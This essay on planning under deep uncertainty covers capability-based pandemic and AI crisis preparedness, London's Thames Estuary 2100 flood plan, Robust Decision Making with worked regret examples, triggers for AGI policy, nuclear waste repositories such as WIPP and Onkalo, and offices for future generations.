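Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior official, told the inquiry that the department had relied too much on plans and now thought more about flexible capabilities. To plan by capability, planners take a varied set of emergencies and list what somebody would have to do in each one, such as develop a test, trace contacts or deliver food to people in isolation. They look for tasks that recur, check whether anyone could carry them out today, and pay to fill the most important gaps. The country then has laboratories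 and trained people that it can combine in different ways, instead of a plan for one disease.

The drawback of this approach is that general tools may help less in the most likely emergency. Suppose the same money could buy either influenza drugs that would save 10,000 lives in an influenza pandemic and none in any other, or laboratories and contact tracers that would save 6,000 lives in either kind of pandemic. The drugs are the better choice if the next pandemic has a more than 60% chance of being influenza, and past pandemics suggest that it does. The case for the laboratories and tracers therefore depends on their other uses, such as responding to Ebola or contaminated food. This work also gives their staff practice between pandemics, while unused drugs eventually expire.

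Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply the method to AI. They chose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, covering loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. They asked which government capabilities would help in each. In most cases, they judged that a government could not use a capability in time unless it had prepared it beforehand. Coordination within and between governments helped in the most scenarios but was seldom decisive by itself. The results are only illustrative, because the team rated just 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

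Planning around capabilities is meant to avoid preparing too narrowly for one threat, but a poor choice of scenarios can bring that problem back. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the United States once derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. The list was therefore skewed towards terrorism, much as Britain's preparations had been skewed towards influenza.

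### What governments have built and cut since

The UK's 2022 risk assessment added more general pandemic scenarios. In autumn 2025 the government ran Exercise Pegasus, its first national pandemic exercise since Cygnus. It also examined all 23 of the country's response capabilities in its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment. But Mengesha and colleagues note that the risk assessment still leaves out emerging dangers more than two years away.

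Some of the capacity built during the pandemic has already gone. A very large testing laboratory at Leamington Spa opened in 2021 and closed within two years. The national infection survey, which tested random households and was admired abroad, stopped in 2023. In July 2024, after both had ended, Hallett recommended keeping the core of the testing system so that it could expand again. Running all of it at full size would have been wasteful, but restarting a laboratory that has closed and lost its staff takes much longer than expanding a small one that is still working.

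The United States has made larger cuts. In August 2025 its health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although developers can adapt these vaccines to a new virus unusually quickly. The country left the WHO in January 2026.

Most other countries have tried to cooperate more closely. The WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and the WHO describes it as legally binding. The United States took no part in the final negotiations, as CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports. Countries cannot sign the agreement yet because they are still negotiating an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them.

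The annex deals with an obstacle to early warning. In 2007 Indonesia withheld bird flu samples because it expected foreign companies to use them to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. Under the agreement, participating companies would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic, with at least half of that share free. Developing countries want companies to sign binding contracts when they receive a pathogen or its genetic sequence. Third World Network, an advocacy group, blames much of the delay on richer countries' reluctance to accept this.

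The negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations*. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on sharing pathogens and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). Member states now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). The Pandemic Agreement cannot take effect until member states settle the annex and 60 countries ratify it, whereas the ozone treaty started with weak limits that its members later tightened.

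## The Thames Estuary plan and the method of robust decisions

Like the ozone negotiators, the planners who defend London against the sea began with modest steps that they could revise later. But they worked out in advance what they might build, what they would have to observe before building it, and how long the work would take. Their plan, Thames Estuary 2100, runs to the end of the century, although nobody knows how far the sea will have risen by then.

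### How London keeps the sea out

London's main flood danger is a storm surge. When low air pressure crosses the Atlantic, the sea beneath it rises into a hump, which grows as it moves down the narrowing North Sea and into the Thames. A surge can raise the water in the estuary by one to three metres, and it is most dangerous when it coincides with an unusually high tide. Central London last flooded this way in 1928. A surge in 1953 drowned people further down the estuary, and the government responded by building the Thames Barrier, a row of ten steel gates that can close off the river at Woolwich. It opened in 1984, and its designers meant it to last until 2030.

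Walls upstream of the Thames Barrier hold back ordinary high tides, and the Environment Agency closes the barrier's gates when a higher tide would spill over the walls, according to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. The walls downstream are taller because the barrier does not protect the land there. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* says the plan benefits 1.42 million people.

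The barrier protects London against surges up to the size that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year. At that rate, the chance of a larger surge over a century is nearly 10%. The risk grows as the sea rises, because smaller, more common surges can then reach the same height.

### Starting with the limits of the defences

The Environment Agency began work on the plan in 2002, spent about £16 million on six years of study, and published the final version in 2012. Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, describe how the London team reversed the usual order, in which planners start with a climate forecast and design defences to match it. The team first worked out how much extra water the existing defences could take and what engineers could do as the water passed each limit. They then asked how soon the water might reach those limits.

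The team looked at extreme water levels, the peaks during storms, which depend on sea level and the size of the surges. They thought the most likely rise by 2100 was 90 cm. For the worst case, they added up the largest plausible contribution from every source they knew of and got 4.2 metres, which later research lowered to 2.7 metres. They had no reliable probabilities for these figures, because the climate models of the time left out some of the ways ice sheets shrink, and nobody knew how warming would affect Atlantic storms.

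Lowering the worst case by a metre and a half changed none of the recommendations for the near future. This suggests that the first steps do not depend on an exact forecast, although raising the worst case by the same amount would have been a harder test. With a rise of about five metres, engineers would struggle to protect London in its present form, and people might have to abandon some districts.

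The team put together four main sets of measures:

- improving the existing barrier and walls, which would cope with a rise of up to about 2.3 metres
- letting surges spill onto marshes downstream, which would store some of the water
- building a new barrier nearer the sea
- building a barrage, a permanent dam across the river with locks for ships, which could cope with even the original worst case of 4.2 metres.

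### Following one path and switching to another

Each set of measures is a path with several steps. On the path that improves the existing system, engineers would raise smaller defences around the estuary once the water had risen by 20–30 cm. At 60–70 cm they would turn the barrier's gates past their normal closed position, so that they stand higher, and restore high walls upstream. At 80–90 cm they would improve the barrier itself and raise the walls downstream.

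The paths do not diverge until the water has risen by more than 50 cm. Planners can therefore raise walls now without knowing whether London will end up with a new barrier or a barrage. They can also change paths later. In one of Reeder and Ranger's examples, London starts by storing flood water on the marshes, then builds a barrage because the sea is rising faster than expected.

Switching paths works only if people decide early enough. For each measure, the planners estimated the water level at which London would need it and the lead time, which is how many years it would take to design, approve and build. The decision is due when the water reaches

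level at which London needs the measure - (rise per year × lead time).

Suppose a new barrier takes 30 years to build and has to be ready when the water is 60 cm higher than today. If the water rises by 1 cm a year, the decision to build it is due in 30 years, when the water is 30 cm higher. At 1.5 cm a year, the decision is due in ten years, when the water is 15 cm higher, and at 2 cm a year it is due now.

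So the planners still need a forecast, but for the next 30 years instead of the next hundred, and they can base it partly on recent measurements. Sea level suits this method because it usually changes slowly and tide gauges record it continuously. The method would work less well if an ice sheet began to collapse, since past measurements would then be a poor guide to the next 30 years.

The Environment Agency watches ten indicators, including sea level, peak water levels, river flows, the condition of the walls, how often the barrier closes, and how many people and buildings are at risk. It reviews them every five years and updates the plan every ten.

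### What the first full update changed

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brought two of the main deadlines forward.

| Deadline | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen system in operation | 2070 | 2070 |

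When the Environment Agency announced the update, it attributed the earlier dates to faster sea-level rise. That helps to explain the new deadline upstream. As the sea rises, more of the ordinary high tides threaten to spill over the upstream walls, so the agency has to close the barrier more often. But engineers can maintain the gates properly only if the barrier closes no more than about 50 times a year on average. Higher walls let more tides pass safely up the river, so the agency can reserve the barrier for storms.

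The choice of a new system was brought forward by ten years because the planners now allow 30 years for approval and construction, instead of 20. The date for having the system in operation stayed the same, so faster sea-level rise does not explain the change. The planners had misjudged how long it takes to build things in England, which they could have checked in 2012.

The required heights stay the same even if the dates change. Some upstream walls have to be about 50 cm higher by 2050 and another 50 cm higher by 2090. A landowner rebuilding a riverside wall can therefore build to the right height without knowing exactly when London will need it.

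There are now seven options for the barrier, four of which have very similar costs and benefits. The other three include locks and a second set of gates, which the agency considers too expensive for the sea-level rise it currently expects. It still thinks London will need the locks and extra gates by 2120, whichever option it chooses first.

### What it costs to keep options open

Keeping options open costs money, because until the agency chooses one it needs rights to the land for all of them, and land in the estuary is in great demand. It has marked out areas of 4 and 7 square kilometres where a new barrier might go and is trying to narrow them down. Delay can also require expensive repairs to old defences or leave people less well protected for a time. The planners calculated that even the cheapest programme of upkeep would bring £88 of benefits for every pound spent, so continuing to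 protect London was an easy choice.

Some people will be less well protected. In the marshes of the outer estuary, where there are few buildings, the agency will mostly maintain the defences at their present height and accept more frequent floods. It also plans to stop using the barrier against smaller river floods in west London and will have to find other ways to protect people there.

The barrier may need replacing earlier than the plan assumes. In August 2026 the IET, a professional body for engineers, cited a *Financial Times* report that officials expect to replace it between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20 billion. Greenwich Wire (2026) reports that Environment Agency officials have told ministers the gates are closing more often than they expected.

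If a new barrier takes 30 years to plan and build, the decision to build it has to be made between 2020 and 2030 for it to be ready between 2050 and 2060. The agency already intends to reassess all the options by 2030, and could use that review to choose one.

The hydrologist Hannah Cloke has also argued for an earlier decision. In PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* she points out that the first barrier opened 31 years after the flood that prompted it, and that nobody had planned for the 50 closures of 2013–14. The agency's monitoring revealed the strain on the barrier more than 20 years before it is due for replacement. But ministers still have to act on the warning, and Britain's pandemic planning failed at that step.

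Recent projections for 2100 are well within the range the planners considered. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives a sea level rise of up to 1.15 metres under a high-warming scenario. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports a British study's projection of 0.4 to 0.6 metres. But the study's worst case for 2300 is more than 15 metres, three times the level at which London would become very hard to protect.

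### Robust Decision Making

The Thames planners could draw all their paths on one page because most of the uncertainty was about how fast the water would rise. Many problems have more uncertain parts. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed a way of using computers to handle such problems. They worked with RAND, an American research organisation, and thought that well-known failures of prediction, among which they counted *The Limits to Growth*, had discouraged people from analysing the distant future. They suggested that analysts ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, instead of what the future will bring. Their method, Robust Decision Making, works roughly as follows.

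1. The people involved list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, the results they care about, and the ways in which these might be connected. Analysts build a computer model from the list.
2. Someone proposes a strategy.
3. The computer runs the strategy through thousands of futures, each with different assumptions. In each one it calculates the strategy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best strategy for that future.
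4. The analysts look for the conditions under which the strategy fails.
5. They amend the strategy to cope with those conditions, often by adding a signal to watch for and a response to it, and then run it again.
6. They show how the remaining strategies compare, and the people involved choose between them.

A model used in this way only has to show what would make a strategy fail, whereas the World3 team tried to show which future was most probable.

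Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment, and found that no fixed policy did well in all the futures. They then tried a policy with a pollution target and searched for the future in which it did worst. This led them to add a "safety valve" that relaxes the target if meeting it becomes too expensive.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2020) describes a study in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two. There were far too many possible futures to test, so a search program selected 1,611 to represent them. Robalino and Lempert then concentrated on the five assumptions that mattered most. They found that the combination could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either clean technologies became much cheaper as their use grew or people learned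 about them by using them. A government can investigate whether these conditions hold without forecasting the energy system of 2100.

### An example with three futures

Suppose a city has three ways of dealing with the sea. It can build high walls now, wait and see, or follow an adaptive plan, which means buying land and strengthening the foundations, then building higher only if the water rises quickly. The table shows the total cost of each, including flood damage, in billions of pounds.

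| Strategy | Low sea | Middle sea | High sea | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build high now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Wait | 2 | 8 | 30 | 20 |
| Adaptive plan | 4 | 9 | 13 | 3 |

If the sea stays low, building high now costs 10 when waiting would have cost 2, so its regret is 8. If the sea rises a lot, waiting costs 20 more than building now. The adaptive plan isn't the cheapest in any of the three futures, but it never costs more than 3 above the cheapest.

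Expected cost depends on the probabilities. If the chances of a low, middle and high sea are 60%, 30% and 10%, the expected cost is

0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 30 = 6.6 for waiting,

0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 13 = 6.4 for the adaptive plan.

If the chances are 70%, 25% and 5%, waiting is cheaper, at 4.9 against 5.7. Building now costs 10 either way.

The city doesn't need to know the exact probabilities. Compared with waiting, the adaptive plan saves 17 if the sea is high and costs at most 2 more if it isn't. If p is the chance of a high sea, the adaptive plan is sure to have the lower expected cost when

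17p > 2(1 - p),

which means when p is above about 10.5%. Building high now can be the cheapest in expectation only if p is above 25%. So an engineer who puts the chance at 12% and one who puts it at 24% can agree on the adaptive plan.

One drawback of using regret is that adding a bad option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose a developer offers to build a tidal power station that would cost the city 40 in a low sea, 30 in a middle sea and only 2 in a high one. Hardly anyone would choose it, and its largest regret is 38. But the best possible result in a high sea is now 2 instead of 10, so the adaptive plan's largest regret rises from 3 to 11. Building high now still has a largest regret of 8, so it becomes the best choice by this measure.

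### A rival to expected value?

Lempert and colleagues recommend choosing a strategy that does well enough across many possible futures, a rule called robust satisficing. They accept that people should look for the best strategy when they know the risks well. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing is a real alternative when nobody knows the probabilities, or whether it seems sensible only because it uses probabilities without stating them.

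Planners can easily use probabilities without noticing. Suppose the city accepts any cost up to 13. Waiting then passes in two of the three futures. If planners judge strategies by the share of futures in which they pass, they are treating every future as equally likely. They could also change the result by splitting the high sea into eight slightly different versions, because waiting would then pass in only two of ten futures. Mogensen and Thorstad trace this method to a 1972 article on robust planning, which acknowledged that counting this way amounts to assuming equal probabilities.

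Comparing the largest regrets avoids this problem, since splitting a future into similar versions barely changes them. But the comparison depends on the most extreme future in the set, however unlikely it is. Planners therefore have to leave out futures that are too far-fetched, which requires some idea of how probable each future is.

Martin Starr proposed another rule in 1966, which helped to inspire the RAND method. It considers every possible way of assigning probabilities to the futures and picks the strategy that has the best expected result under the largest share of these assignments. In the example, it picks the adaptive plan, which is best under about 60% of them, compared with 25% for building now and 15% for waiting. As Mogensen and Thorstad point out, the rule gives equal weight to every assignment, which is itself a judgement about probability. Because the rule looks for the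 strategy that is most often best, someone can use it to seek robustness without settling for a strategy that is only good enough.

Settling for good enough needs a separate defence, because the result depends heavily on the limit people set. If the city accepts any cost up to 13, building now and the adaptive plan both stay within the limit in every future, and the rule doesn't favour either. If it accepts only 12, only building now does. Lempert and colleagues define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of futures, but Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how small the regret has to be.

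The robust choice also depends on what the planners want to be robust against. Across the three futures, it is the adaptive plan. But suppose the planners trust the two sets of probabilities above and can't decide between them. Waiting costs 0.2 more than the adaptive plan under one set and 0.8 less under the other, so waiting is the robust choice because its largest regret is 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the adaptive plan.

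So robust satisficing can conflict with maximizing expected value. A planner who fully trusts the estimated 5% chance of a high sea, and still chooses the adaptive plan, is paying an expected 0.8 billion to avoid a possible cost of 30 billion. Choosing it because the 5% might be too low is closer to correcting the probabilities than to rejecting expected value. Planners probably do some of both, and searching for the conditions under which a strategy fails is useful in either case.

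Mogensen and Thorstad also distinguish what makes a decision right from what procedure helps people decide well. Robust satisficing might be a good procedure even if expected value is the right standard, because people's probability estimates for 2100 are unreliable. That would also make it useful to donors who are clueless about the long-run effects of their actions. But we would need evidence that people who use it make better decisions, and the method is too new to have a record on policies that take decades to show results.

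### Futures that nobody included

Lempert and colleagues hope that a large enough set of futures will include one close to what happens. But people choose what goes into the model, and running it more often doesn't add what they left out. A million runs of World3, for example, would still contain no wars. The computer can search for futures in which a strategy fails, but only among those the model can produce.

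This is the method's main weakness. The same weakness left Britain's pandemic planners without a scenario between a few hundred deaths and several hundred thousand. Running a large set of futures can make the problem worse if people assume that many runs must cover the full range of possibilities. Reeder and Ranger recommend preparing for surprises with measures that help in almost any flood, such as emergency planning, better warnings and good maintenance.

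The choice of futures also affects the result of *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (July 2026). Rennels, Errickson and colleagues assembled 100 models of the climate and the economy from published research. They calculated the best path for cutting emissions in each model, tested every path in all 100, and chose the one whose largest regret was smallest. That path reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the path with the best average result when all the models count equally.

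Faster cuts do better by this measure because emitting too much is usually a worse mistake than emitting too little. Paths that emitted about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than was best had about four times the average regret of paths that emitted 500 billion tonnes less than was best. Peak warming on the chosen path averaged 2.2°C and stayed at or below 2.6°C in every model. Across all the paths, it reached as much as 5°C.

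The largest regrets came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Economists disagree about whether it does. Without those models, the case for cutting emissions so quickly would probably be weaker, so the result depends on judging them plausible enough to include.

Rennels and colleagues found that the path with the smallest average regret also reaches zero in 2050, which suggests that the date doesn't depend only on the worst case. This result is puzzling because averaging regrets should rank strategies in the same order as averaging their results. In the city example, every strategy's average regret is its average cost minus 6.67. The thirty-year difference may come from how the researchers measured regret, or from choosing among only 100 paths.

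Their paths also don't change as people learn more. If cuts could speed up later, a slow start might be less of a disadvantage, although they could not undo all the warming from earlier emissions. The models also leave out climate tipping points. Including them could strengthen the case for faster cuts.

### Triggers for AI policy

RAND researchers have since applied adaptive planning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sort policies by what should trigger them. They think governments should keep investing in innovation regardless of when they expect AGI to arrive. Governments should base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, and help for workers can wait for visible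 effects such as job losses. Planners who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if, for example, AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research.

These triggers are harder to use than the ones on the Thames. Tide gauges measure the height of the water, but people can disagree about what share of research AI has automated. AI can also change much faster than sea level. If a government needs five years to prepare and AI systems become dangerous one year after the trigger, it will be too late even if it notices the trigger on the first day. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators in real time instead of once a year. That shortens the delay in noticing the trigger but not the time needed to prepare, so measures with long lead times have to start before the trigger.

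## Nuclear waste: planning for ten thousand years with institutions that may not last

The Thames planners can count on somebody reading the tide gauges in 2080. The designers of a nuclear waste repository, a set of deep tunnels for burying waste permanently, can't assume that anybody will be watching it for most of the time the waste stays dangerous. American rules require them to show that the waste will stay underground for at least 10,000 years, but let them rely on guards for only the first 100.

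### What American law requires

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) lies 655 metres down in a bed of salt in New Mexico. Since 1999 it has taken clothing, tools and sludge contaminated with plutonium from making nuclear weapons. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much radioactive material may escape over 10,000 years. The chance of exceeding the limit must be below one in ten, and the chance of exceeding ten times the limit below one in a thousand.

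Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Assurance requirements*, the government should control a disposal site for as long as is practicable, but safety calculations can't rely on that control after 100 years. They may rely on warning markers and archives for longer, but the rule reprinted in J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Passive institutional controls* limits this to several hundred years and forbids assuming that they work perfectly. When EPA certified WIPP in 1998, it refused to let the calculations rely on markers and archives at all.

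The waste will still be dangerous when the 10,000-year legal period ends. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,100 years, so 75% of it will remain.

In 2001 EPA also set a 10,000-year safety standard for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the government planned to bury spent fuel from power stations. But Congress had ordered EPA to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, which thought the geology was predictable for about a million years and expected the highest doses long after the first 10,000. A federal appeals court threw out the 10,000-year limit in 2004. EPA's 2008 rule allows a person living nearby to receive up to 0.15 millisieverts of radiation a year for the first 10,000 years, and up to 1 millisievert a year after that until the million-year mark. Americans get about 3 millisieverts a year from natural sources.

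EPA's limits therefore allow someone living 10,001 years from now to receive nearly seven times the dose allowed a few years earlier. EPA defended the higher limit by pointing out that dose calculations become less certain further into the future. This uncertainty is a reason to distrust the calculated doses, but it doesn't make a given dose less harmful.

### A safety case without a forecast of society

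Engineers first look for geologically stable sites. The salt at WIPP is about 250 million years old and would have dissolved long ago if much water had flowed through it. It also creeps under pressure, so it will slowly close around the waste. In early calculations, no radioactive material left the repository and its shafts for 50,000 years if nobody disturbed the site.

Finland has no such salt and relies on several barriers. The fuel is a ceramic that hardly dissolves in water without oxygen. Workers seal it in iron canisters with a copper shell, which corrodes very slowly deep underground, and pack clay around them. The clay swells when wet and holds back water. The last barrier is more than 400 metres of rock.

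Using several barriers makes a repository much safer only if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. If three barriers each have a 1% chance of failing early, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail early is one in a million. But if there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that engineers have misunderstood the groundwater in a way that ruins all three, the overall risk is about one in a thousand. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

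Natural uranium deposits are a partial check on whether buried waste can stay contained. At Cigar Lake in Canada, uranium ore has lain in clay more than 400 metres down for about 1.3 billion years without leaving a trace at the surface. This shows that such containment is possible but not that it is common, because geologists can't find deposits that have leaked away.

Future people are harder to plan for than rock, and EPA handles this by fixing the assumptions about them. EPA's *Recertification CARD No. 25* explains that, to avoid "unverifiable and unbounded speculation", WIPP's operators must assume that society will stay as it is when they apply, though the climate and geology may change. Under the guidance in *Appendix C to Part 191* of the Code of Federal Regulations, the calculations can leave out events with less than a one-in-10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years. The worst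 human intrusion they need to consider is someone accidentally drilling into the waste while exploring for resources.

The guidance assumed up to 30 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years in rock like WIPP's. The planned waste rooms covered about 0.114 square kilometres, so the expected number of boreholes through waste is

30 × 0.114 ≈ 3.4.

If drillers choose their spots at random, the chance that they all miss the waste is e^(-3.4), or about 3%. The applicant therefore assumes that somebody will very probably hit it, and doesn't have to forecast whether anyone will. It does have to show that the material brought to the surface stays within the limits.

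This conditional projection still depends on a trend. EPA's 1996 rules for WIPP replaced the guidance figure with the region's actual drilling rate over the previous century. That gave about 47 boreholes per square kilometre per 10,000 years in the first application and 67 in the 2014 one, because oil companies had drilled more wells in between. Nobody expects them to keep drilling for 10,000 years, but overestimating the rate errs on the side of safety, and the operators have to update it every five years while WIPP is open.

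### Sixteen experts and four ways to imagine the future

Before EPA settled on using past drilling rates, Sandia National Laboratories, which did WIPP's safety calculations, asked experts to estimate the chance of intrusion. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes how a committee chose 16 people from 70 volunteers. The 16 included a sociologist, a historian, several physicists, an environmental lawyer, and the physicist and science fiction writer Gregory Benford. They toured the site and split into four teams, which then worked separately for about two months.

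The Boston team started with ways of breaking into the repository and worked backwards to the kind of society that might do it. It also wrote detailed stories, including one in which New Mexico leaves the United States and joins Mexico. The Southwest team combined who might control the area with whether technology advances, declines or alternates between the two. One Washington team based its futures on how much people consume, and put the chance of a collapse caused by war or political upheaval at one in six. The other Washington team worked through every combination of four factors: wealth and technology, government control, climate, and resource prices.

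The table gives some of their estimates of the chance that each kind of intrusion happens at least once in 10,000 years.

| Team | Intrusion | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Drilling for oil and gas | 3.7% |
| Boston | Wells for pumping liquid waste underground (three experts) | 1.1%, 29% and 82% |
| Boston | Reopening the site to store more waste | 49% |
| Southwest | Drilling and excavation | 6.9% |
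| Washington A | Exploring for and extracting resources | 20% |
| Washington B | Drilling for oil and gas | 1.0% |
| Washington B | Archaeology and other science | 3.0% |

The categories differ too much for these estimates to be added or averaged. Hora and colleagues' summary gives the overall chance of intrusion as 1% to 7% for the two teams that estimated it directly, but their detailed figures for Washington A are well above that range. The estimates for waste wells came by post, without reasons, and differ by a factor of 75, so it is hard to see how anyone could use them in a safety calculation.

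The Boston and Washington B teams' figures are so low because both teams thought drilling for oil would end within 300 to 500 years of the site's closure, once the oil was gone or people had stopped using it. The EPA guidance implied about 90 times as many boreholes through the waste as the Boston team expected. The experts may well be right, but the higher figure is the safer basis for a design, since a repository that can withstand several boreholes will also hold if nobody drills.

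All the teams doubted that the government would last. The Southwest team gave a 0.1% chance that the United States would control the site throughout the 10,000 years. If the risk of losing control is constant, that estimate still implies that American control would last about 1,450 years on average, nearly six times as long as the country has existed.

### Whether and how to warn people

A waste site can be more dangerous if people partly remember it than if they forget it. The Boston team judged archaeologists fifty times more likely to dig at the site if it survived as a legend than if everyone had forgotten it. Two of the four teams suggested that Sandia consider leaving the site unmarked.

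Sandia nevertheless asked a second panel to design markers, because the law requires them. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) reports the results. The panel's 13 members included a linguist, an architect, an archaeologist, two materials scientists, and Frank Drake and Jon Lomberg, who had worked on the messages aboard the Voyager probes.

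The panel's two teams agreed on huge banks of earth, inscribed stones, small warnings buried in the ground, rooms with detailed information, and copies of the records elsewhere. They also agreed that the messages should be true, so that people would believe them, and that the materials should be worthless, so that nobody would steal them. They disagreed about whether a place can frighten people from any culture. Team A wanted jagged earthworks around an empty centre, with carvings of horrified and sickened faces. Team B preferred a plain layout that led visitors to a central granite structure, and relied much more on sequences of pictures. Team A feared that people would recognise the figures in these pictures but not understand the message, as often happens with cave paintings.

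The panel also estimated how well its markers would work. The table shows the chances 10,000 years after closure, for people drilling for water.

| Technology compared with today | Markers survive: Team A | Markers survive: Team B | Drillers understand surviving markers: Team A | Drillers understand surviving markers: Team B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More advanced | 50–70% | 85% | 40–95% | 99% |
| Less advanced | 60–85% | 40% | 1–50% | 30% |

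Team A thought that an advanced society might clear the markers away, whereas Team B thought the markers would fare better in such a society. For a less advanced society, multiplying Team B's figures gives a 12% chance that the warning survives and makes sense. Within Team A, the architect Michael Brill's figures give 40% and the archaeologist Maureen Kaplan's less than 1%. Neither team estimated how likely people who understood the warning would be to obey it, and Team A considered its job done once they understood.

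People who can't read the warning might still be able to drill 655 metres down. In 1835, workers at Zigong in China reached 1,001 metres without engines. They were drilling for brine, which salt beds often contain.

The markers look more useful over a shorter period. Both teams gave them at least an 85% chance of surviving for 500 years, and most members thought that drillers in a society like ours would still understand them. The first panel expected people to drill for oil during those same centuries. The Energy Department had meant to combine the two panels' judgements into a rate of intrusion that changed over time, according to *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments*. But EPA required past drilling rates instead, so the safety case no longer depended on these judgements. Nobody has built the full set of markers yet. The current plan is for WIPP to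 take waste until about 2033, and the government intends to extend that, according to *WIPP Environmental Impact Statements 2012-2025* by SRIC, a campaign group.

### Finland's Onkalo

On 22 October 2026 Finland licensed the world's first permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel, Onkalo, on the island of Olkiluoto. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the waste company Posiva may bury up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium there in about 3,300 canisters. Burial hasn't started, and the nuclear regulator still has to inspect the finished facility. Posiva has given no start date, but Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) estimates that burial will begin in the first half of 2027.

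Finland has worked on its spent nuclear fuel repository for more than 40 years. The regulator and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on it since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). The government wanted the regulator's opinion on the operating licence by the end of 2023 but did not receive it until August 2026.

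Posiva expects to keep burying fuel until the 2120s and then fill in the tunnels. At its planned maximum of 60 canisters a year, burying 3,300 canisters would take 55 years, but the work will take longer because fuel has to cool for decades first and the reactors are still producing more. The licence runs until the end of 2070, so somebody will have to renew it. Posiva must give the regulator a new safety review within ten years, and the state takes responsibility after closure. Finnish institutions therefore have to keep working for another century before Onkalo no longer depends on them.

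Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, named a stable society as one of the conditions for getting the licence. It also helped that Finnish power companies have paid into a state-run waste fund since the 1980s, so electricity users bear most of the cost, which is estimated at about €5 billion.

### Offices for future generations

Several countries have tried to give future people a voice by creating an office to speak for them.

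| Office | Main powers | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations (2001) | Give opinions on bills, demand information, ask parliament for time to prepare an opinion | Parliament appointed nobody after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006 and abolished the office in 2010 |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations (2008) | Investigate complaints, call on polluters to stop, take part in court cases | In 2012 the government's new constitution reduced it to a deputy's post under a general ombudsman |
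| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner (2016) | Advise public bodies, review their decisions, make recommendations that they have to answer | Has outlasted both of the others |

Shlomo Shoham, the retired judge who ran Israel's office, had no veto, but he could delay a bill by asking for more time. Members of parliament complained that the office interfered in their work and cost too much. Hungary's first ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, had his own staff of lawyers and scientists, and his successors had fewer people and less independence. The Welsh commissioner can't stop anything, which might explain why that office has lasted. Three cases can't prove it, though, and Hungary's government was weakening many independent institutions at the time.

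The three offices had about 20 years of full operation between them, and two of them lost it, which is roughly one loss every ten years. At a constant 10% a year, an office would have about a one-in-38,000 chance of lasting a century. The real odds are surely better, because institutions that survive their first years tend to become harder to remove. Some Dutch water boards, which maintain dikes and drain land, date from the 13th century. If their members had abolished them, the members' own land would soon have flooded, whereas nobody in parliament feels the loss of an office that represents people who don't exist yet.

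An institution can last without having much influence. Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The best-known decision credited to it came in 2019, when the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected a motorway around Newport that a planning inspector had recommended. The future generations commissioner had opposed the road, but Drakeford cited its cost and environmental damage, so he might have rejected it without the Act.

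Wales's Auditor General found in 2020 that public bodies were applying the Act but needed to improve. A 2025 finding was that the Act had led to some good work but had not changed the whole system as intended. The Act is also hard to enforce. In 2019 a judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge a school closure because she considered its wording too general.

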